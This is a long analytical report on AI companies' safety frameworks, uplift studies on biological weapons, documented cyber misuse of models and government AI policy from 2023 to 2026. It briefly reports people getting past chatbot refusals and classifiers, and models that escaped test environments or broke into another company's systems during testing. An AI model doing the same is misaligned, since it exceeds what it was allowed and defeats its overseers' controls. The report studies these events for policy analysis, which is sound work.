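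It also argued that detailed rules go out of date. The history of Anthropic's threshold for AI automating AI research supports this. Anthropic redefined it in February, April and July 2026, and wrote that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some of these changes cleared up ambiguities. But a company can't expect outsiders to trust its judgement on whether its models have reached a threshold if it keeps redefining that threshold as they approach it.

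In return for the weaker promises, Anthropic agreed to publish regular risk reports and have outsiders review them in some circumstances. An early result is *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A purely internal process would not have made this disagreement public. However, METR could not overrule Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the review.

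On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy had allowed it to pause whenever it saw fit, but nobody could have predicted from the text when it would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not think voluntary policies are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for laws that would require developers to assess their risks and submit to testing, audits and evaluators working inside the company.

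## How strong is the evidence that models help people cause mass harm?

The companies' thresholds depend on the claim that someone with a model could do serious harm that they could not do with a search engine. Anthropic had not established whether this was true when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Researchers test the claim with uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with similar people who don't.

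### How an uplift study works

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing a task under three conditions. In the first, people work with ordinary tools such as search engines. In the second, the model works alone, and in the third, people work with the model. Uplift is then a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with the model as without it, and a ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite. Testing the model alone shows whether people added anything or just passed on its answers.

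The comparison group is essential because much dangerous information is already public. Ordinary red-teaming usually stops once a model has produced something harmful, so it can't show whether a search engine would have helped an attacker just as much.

Researchers can't ask people to build a weapon to test whether a model helps, so they use a substitute, such as a written plan, a set of exam questions or a harmless laboratory procedure. Experts can judge whether a plan makes sense, but a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police.

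Vaccaro and colleagues argue that these studies should also be unusually sensitive, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They suggest recruiting enough participants for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold improvement. They say the existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked control conditions or used inconsistent methods.

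### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first tests, a class exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. The chatbots rarely refused, and two groups got past the refusals with tricks they found online.

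Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. Their exercise can't support so strong a claim. It had no comparison group working without a chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much the chatbots helped, and nobody tried to carry out the advice. The chatbots also overlooked a major obstacle to making one of the viruses. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative and that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. The exercise did show that safety training in 2023 barely hindered people who asked politely for help.

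### Twelve teams plan an attack

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study by RAND, an American research organisation, that added a comparison group. Twelve teams of three played attackers, such as a doomsday cult, in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

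Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack needs both parts to work. One plan scored 4.5 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

Plans from teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). All 12 plans had serious flaws, and none came close to 7, the score for a satisfactory plan.

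The study had so few teams that it could have missed a modest benefit. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would not have made the average plan workable, but it would have been worth knowing about.

Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to a model. Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on one of the scenarios. The two whose members knew little about biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest in the study. Judging from its chat logs, this team seems to have done well because its members read scientific papers carefully. Its plan also did not go through the round of expert discussion that lowered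 the other scores by more than half a point on average.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The study therefore tested a model with its safeguards in place. This is the right test for a product on sale, but it may underestimate what the model could do without safeguards. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. RAND's press material said more broadly that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might overstate a result about planning alone.

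In the same month, OpenAI published a 100-person trial comparing GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone. The company reported at most a mild improvement, which it did not consider conclusive. This trial also assessed written answers. By early 2024, the two best comparisons had found no clear uplift, and neither had tested laboratory work.

### High scores in virology

Models improved quickly after that. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of questions that experts wrote about laboratory work with viruses. *Bioweapons*, an online summary of research, reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored in the 94th percentile of experts. This ranking shows that a general chatbot could compete with specialists on questions in their own field, though not how many questions it got right.

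The test has no comparison group of novices, so it measures the model's ability rather than how much the model helps people. Its questions also use experts' technical vocabulary, but someone without training might not know what to ask or be able to spot a wrong answer.

Anthropic ran its own uplift trials in 2025, including some practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists this work among studies that had ten participants or fewer, covered only short tasks, or both. Results from such small groups are very uncertain. If five of ten people succeed with a model and two of ten succeed without one, the uplift is 2.5. But even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in six. Trials of this size could hardly have shown whether Opus 4 gave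 novices significant help.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could spend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, without instruction, attempting five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The virus was harmless, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

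Four people with a model (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the procedure, compared with five people without one (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a model cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Before the trial, the team assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without a model and 40.4 per cent with one. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

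Some results suggested that the models helped. On the simplest core task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of novices succeeded with a model and 55.3 per cent without one, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The team also tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and the group with a model had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, the upper limit is well below the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues used as an example of a worrying effect.

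The limit applies to novices using the models of mid-2025 for single tasks. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the work easier than a real project would be. But the participants had only four hours' training in using models, and 40 per cent of those with a model never uploaded a photograph of their work. The developers had switched off the safety classifiers, so refusals probably don't explain the small effect, though they might in RAND's study.

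### Why the results differ

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores.

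All of these tasks took place on a computer, where a model can supply a correct answer and the novice only has to copy it. In a lab, a model can't use a pipette for the novice, and it has trouble teaching someone to recognise unhealthy cells by sight. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because videos can show hand technique. Over the eight weeks, people with a model became less convinced that it was helping, while people without one became more convinced that one would have helped.

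Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone than when novices used them, because the novices ignored good advice or didn't ask for it. A model's high test score is therefore a poor estimate of what an untrained user will achieve with it, though the gap may shrink as people gain experience and models depend less on skilful questioning.

The other difference is that RAND's teams used models from summer 2023, while Hong's participants had models two years newer. RAND's null result is therefore not evidence about the newer models. The studies are consistent with early models giving little help with either knowledge or practical work, and later ones giving substantial help with knowledge and perhaps modest help with practical work. None of the studies tested the models of late 2026.

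### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics argue that lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle to a biological attack. An attacker needs practical skill, equipment and living material, must keep the project secret, and has to want to kill large numbers of people. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. Only 36 (about 0.02 per cent) used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths was zero. In Hong's trial, more than nine in ten people failed even with a laboratory, free materials and eight weeks, which supports the point about skill.

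However, past attackers have sometimes failed for lack of knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money and clearly wanted to kill people, tried to use a bacterial toxin and failed because, according to Mouton and colleagues, its members did not understand the bacterium. A good tutor might have helped them. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. But their examples concern only the guidance, and Hong's trial shows how much can go wrong between good guidance and a finished product.

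A more convincing reply is that the chances of overcoming each obstacle multiply together, so weakening one obstacle raises the total risk even if the others stay in place. Suppose 50 groups attempt an attack over some period, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.05. If models make each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that number rises to 0.07. If they also lead twice as many groups to try, it rises to 0.14. These inputs are invented, but they show that the number of groups that try matters as much as their chance of success, and no uplift study measures how many groups try.

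GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts this kind of estimate using historical cases and expert forecasts. It notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take such threats, especially from people acting alone. The sceptics are probably right that a model alone won't turn a novice into a bioweapons maker, but that doesn't make the risk negligible, because one success could kill so many people.

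### Hackers already use the models

Cyberattacks are carried out on computers, where a model can act on its own, and they don't require laboratory skill or scarce materials. A good test score is therefore stronger evidence that a model could contribute to a real attack than it is for attacks that do require them. There are also documented cases of models being used in cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. In another, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's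 cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate collected login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

These cases show that attackers use models in real operations and find them useful. We can't measure uplift from them, because nobody can observe the same criminals working without a model, and ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale long before it used one. Anthropic judged uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. The harms were theft, extortion and spying, which are serious but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

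Anthropic also found a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Claude's safeguards had blocked many but not all of the group's requests. Conventional weapons are not among the main hazards in the frontier safety frameworks, though Anthropic's usage rules forbid such work.

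### Was Mythos overhyped?

The Mythos model, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, divided opinion. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked exaggerated and that many security specialists had reacted calmly. But only selected organisations had access during that month, so the calm reaction is weak evidence of what would have followed a general release.

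Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates finding software flaws from writing exploits for them. To measure exploit writing, the research group combined about 15 tests into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

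The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's ability was real, and that wide access to it would force companies to repair flaws much faster.

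The British government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

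Withholding a model could only delay attackers' access to its abilities. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from hostile actors.

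### Scientists with banned accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report also contains five biological cases, which the company presents as the first public evidence of this kind from any private firm. In one, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, could make a virus more dangerous. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help and some help with study design.

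The people involved were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. They had disguised their location, and the company banned their accounts. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or treatments. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

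The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is more alarming than the evidence supports. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the newspaper that the company did not know whether the research was meant for weapons. Susan Monarez, an outside microbiologist who read the report before publication, saw in it real-world support for the fear that hostile groups were secretly trying to use advanced AI. The cases show that state-linked researchers want these models enough to evade the company's controls, but Anthropic's report says they do not show an imminent biological threat.

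These cases also show a limit of classifiers. In the two cases about toxins, Anthropic's filter let most of the work through because the company had designed it to stop novices from recreating known weapons. A filter can't tell whether an expert wants a painkiller or a poison when both begin with the same molecule. Anthropic now argues for giving such abilities only to users it has checked.

### What the evidence supported at each date

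When Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023, they had experts' impressions of what models could produce but almost no controlled evidence about what people could do with that output. This was enough to justify testing every new model, which is much of what the frameworks promised, but not to claim that existing models enabled amateurs to cause pandemics.

The null results of early 2024 gave companies no reason to stop testing, since the studies were small and the models were soon out of date. But these results make it hard to argue that companies prioritized biological weapons because the evidence was strong. By the time OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, a large experiment had already shown that GPT-3 could change opinions, but no public trial of similar size had shown that any model helped people make a weapon. OpenAI had a defensible reason for prioritizing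 biology, which was that the possible harm was much greater.

By May 2025 models were matching experts on written tests, and Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were a reasonable precaution. They caused ordinary users little inconvenience, and waiting for proof would have meant waiting for a trial whose results did not appear until February 2026. The trial suggested that models helped novices less than many had feared. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of people with a model would complete the core tasks, and about 5 per cent did.

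For cyberattacks, the evidence from 2026 justified strong restrictions on the most capable models. Independent tests consistently showed that these models were capable of such attacks, criminals and spies were already using weaker models, and an OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems during testing.

The case for biological restrictions had changed. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer say this of its newest models. Trials with novices can't settle whether those models could meaningfully help sophisticated users. At a meeting in Singapore in May, researchers, developers and officials from several countries had prioritized better uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Companies had by then been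 setting their own biological thresholds for more than two years.

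## How far did governments' security concerns drive the change?

Most of the dates suggest that the companies' concern did not come from governments, even though governments have worked for decades to control germs, nuclear material and hacking. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 for weapons risks, eleven months before the White House announced any company promises on the subject. During 2023, companies took their findings to officials, and governments then wrote many of the same hazards into their own documents.

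### Promises and testimony in July 2023

WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) dates the first promises to 21 July and names the seven companies that made them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to red-team any new model more powerful than those already released, with significant attention to five subjects:

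- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of connecting models to tools, including control of physical systems
- the ability of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The list did not include nuclear weapons. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). OpenAI had to do little new to meet the commitments, because its GPT-4 system card had covered all five subjects in March, including a test of whether the model could copy itself.

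Four days after the announcement, Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared before a Senate subcommittee. His statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), sorts the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. Within two or three years, he thought, people might misuse models to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. The most distant risk was systems that escape human control. He asked the senators to concentrate on the middle group.

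Amodei's main evidence was Anthropic's red-teaming with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that models could supply some of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". He expected later models to fill all the gaps without added safeguards. This was an extrapolation, and the 2025 laboratory trial gave it little support in the case of novices.

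Amodei also told the senators that Anthropic had recently briefed government officials, who all found the results disquieting. He wanted government to take a lead in this kind of testing, with national security risks given "top priority". Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reports that Democrats and Republicans discussed the danger at the hearing.

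This is fairly direct evidence that a company warned a government, but companies weren't the only ones giving warnings. Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had described similar concerns to the Senate on 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Matheny had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House until 2022. Security specialists, some of whom moved between government and research, were therefore already worried about AI-assisted biological attacks. Public documents can't show who first raised the concern with whom in private.

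### From five subjects to four

President Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) shows how broad it was, with policies on workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights. Its strictest demands on developers were much narrower. They applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such a risk:

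1. making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
3. evading human control through deception

Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-teaming results. Until federal standards for red-teaming existed, the results had to cover biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These closely match four of the five subjects from July. Developers did not have to report on the fifth, bias and discrimination, although the order required agencies to address it in other ways.

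The legal basis probably helps to explain the omission. Biden imposed the duty under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence. That power fits weapons much better than prejudice in hiring, so even a government that cared about both could more easily compel companies to address the risk from weapons.

The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also addressed attackers' access to materials, which AI companies cannot control by filtering their models' answers. It called for a system to screen purchases of synthetic DNA, and told agencies that fund life science research to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that use it.

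Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union met in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they wrote that they were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that amplify disinformation. They also listed deliberate misuse and loss of control as risks. They called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" in an earlier paragraph, but the joint agenda at the end covers only the risks of the most advanced models. Both China and the United States signed, which suggests that pandemics and hacking were easier to agree on than fairness or free speech.

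Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy about six weeks before the order and the declaration, so neither can have prompted it. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks came afterwards, and governments may have sped them up. Governments certainly helped to spread the practice. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and Meta and Amazon released theirs shortly before the third summit in February 2025.

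### What only a government knows

A company can hire virologists to judge a model's answers about viruses, but answers about nuclear weapons are harder to check because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A tester without clearance may not be able to tell whether a model's answer is right, and a company that tried to find out could break the law.

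Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before. It did not disclose what the testers found, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude could provide dangerous information.

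The work later produced a classifier, which Anthropic announced on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two sides built it without sharing their secrets:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year in a secure environment.
2. From what they learned, they wrote a list of signs that separate weapons work from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a level of classification that let Anthropic see it.
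3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, because it could not hand over its users' conversations, and ran them through the classifier.
5. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms and was right about 96.2 per cent of all prompts. Its only errors were therefore the 5.2 per cent of dangerous prompts it missed, which means that roughly 73 per cent of the test prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent could still raise no false alarms on so few. Real users mostly ask about nuclear subjects for ordinary reasons, so at that rate false alarms would far outnumber correct ones.

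The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

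Amodei had asked for this kind of help in July 2023. Biden's order then gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan tools for testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, and the NNSA began its work on Claude within that time. Anthropic could not have developed a way to act on the danger of nuclear misuse without the government's help, though it did not get the idea of that danger from the government.

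### Safety becomes security

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon founded its own. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American institute test their models for national security risks before release. The following year, both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

The British government announced on 14 February 2025, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they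 were right, the new name mostly described what the staff were already doing.

Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the parliamentary committee on science. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. He also wrote that the country could not ignore risks from the models themselves or from people misusing them. Bias remained a government concern, but the specialist scientists testing the most advanced models would not focus on it. In July 2026 the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) still described the institute's mandate as covering both safety and security.

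The American change had a more openly political motive. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). In a new order that month, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). On 3 June, the administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

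But he kept much of the testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors and hostile influence in systems from rival countries. The list omitted nuclear weapons, perhaps because CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations.

If the order had been the main reason for the companies' weapons policies, they could have relaxed those policies after Trump revoked it in early 2025. Instead Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May, and its work with the NNSA continued. The change of government may still have affected which hazards companies thought worth their effort. Both administrations wanted tests on biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, while work on bias had lost White House support. But the companies'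 frameworks had left out bias since 2023, so the politics of 2025 can't explain the original decision to exclude it.

### Rules in Europe and California

The European Union and California went further and turned some of these concerns into legal duties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Every signatory to its chapter on the most advanced models must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination.

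California's SB 53, which the governor signed that September after vetoing a stricter bill a year earlier, defines "catastrophic risk" more tightly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
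- escaped the control of its developer or user

The Californian list includes neither manipulation nor bias. The law also excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form, a test similar to the comparison in an uplift study. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, which had been void for eight months by then. California dealt with children's use of companion chatbots in a separate law.

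The four European risks closely resemble the list in OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023. The resemblance doesn't prove that the independent experts who drafted the code copied OpenAI's list, since they consulted companies, academics and campaigners. But OpenAI had grouped these hazards well before the EU made them part of its rules.

OpenAI restored manipulation to its list of severe risks in 2026 to comply with such rules. This is the clearest case of a government changing what a company officially counts as a severe risk. Google DeepMind had added the same hazard two months after the code appeared, which suggests that the code played a part, though DeepMind may already have been planning the change. Both changes widened the companies' lists beyond weapons and hacking.

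### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, including for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should oversee it all.

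The three named threats are the same ones CAISI was given in 2025. The accord also says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this clause to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models got out of their test environments. Here too the companies encountered the problem first, this time in their own tests.

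The table compares the hazards in the accord with those in the earlier documents.

| Document | Weapons and cyberattacks | Other hazards | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological; cyber | Tool use, self-replication | On the same list |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | CBRN; cyber | Evading human control | In other parts of the order |
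| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology; cyber | Loss of control, disinformation | In a separate paragraph |
| UK government on its renamed institute, February 2025 | Chemical, biological; cyber | Fraud, child sexual abuse | Left to other programmes |
| U.S. Department of Commerce on CAISI, June 2025 | Biological, chemical; cyber | Backdoors and influence in foreign systems | Not mentioned |
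| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN; cyber | Loss of control, harmful manipulation | Only through fundamental rights |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN; cyber | Escaping control, serious crimes by unsupervised models | Not included |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Biological, chemical; cyber | Unintended hacking by models | Not among the reported hazards |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, for the Associated Press, that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised them. Internal audits could still be a change for some developers, since most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored received no credit for internal audits.

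The arrangement's obvious weakness is enforcement. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the arrangement, and said he would soon name someone to oversee it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

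The companies that made the 2023 commitments intended them to last until regulation replaced them. The signatories of 2026 likewise wrote that it "may make sense" to turn their steps into law over time. On the day he signed, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development, so American federal policy still depended on the companies to carry out the controls and report what went wrong.

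## Did existential-risk ideas or regulatory strategy move the companies?

The companies had largely drawn up the list of hazards before governments adopted it, so the reason for the list must lie with the companies. One explanation is that some founders and funders believed AI posed an existential risk, meaning it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and worried about engineered pandemics for the same reason. The other explanation is strategy, since warnings of catastrophe can impress investors and may lead to rules that hurt rivals more.

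If existential-risk ideas moved the companies, the first weapons policies should have come from people who held those ideas early, and the policies should have survived when they became expensive. If regulatory strategy moved them, companies should have favoured rules that burden competitors or deal with distant hazards, and resisted rules that restrict their own conduct. A company can have both motives.

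### Believers before there were products

Some founders described AI as an existential risk long before their companies sold chatbots. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, ranked AI first among the century's risks, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

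Anthropic's ties to these ideas are the closest. Vox Media describes the company's outlook as heavily informed by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and pays particular attention to threats to human survival. Anthropic also published its safety framework first, in September 2023. OpenAI had the leading model at the time, so it should have published first if capability alone had decided the order. But OpenAI had recruited weapons experts to test GPT-4 a year earlier, and Anthropic, as a young company known for safety, had a commercial reason to publish before its rivals.

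The early frameworks covered both weapons and models acting on their own, which is a better sign that the companies believed the existential-risk ideas. Hardly any customers were asking for protection from a model that escapes, but people who worried about existential risk had discussed that possibility for years.

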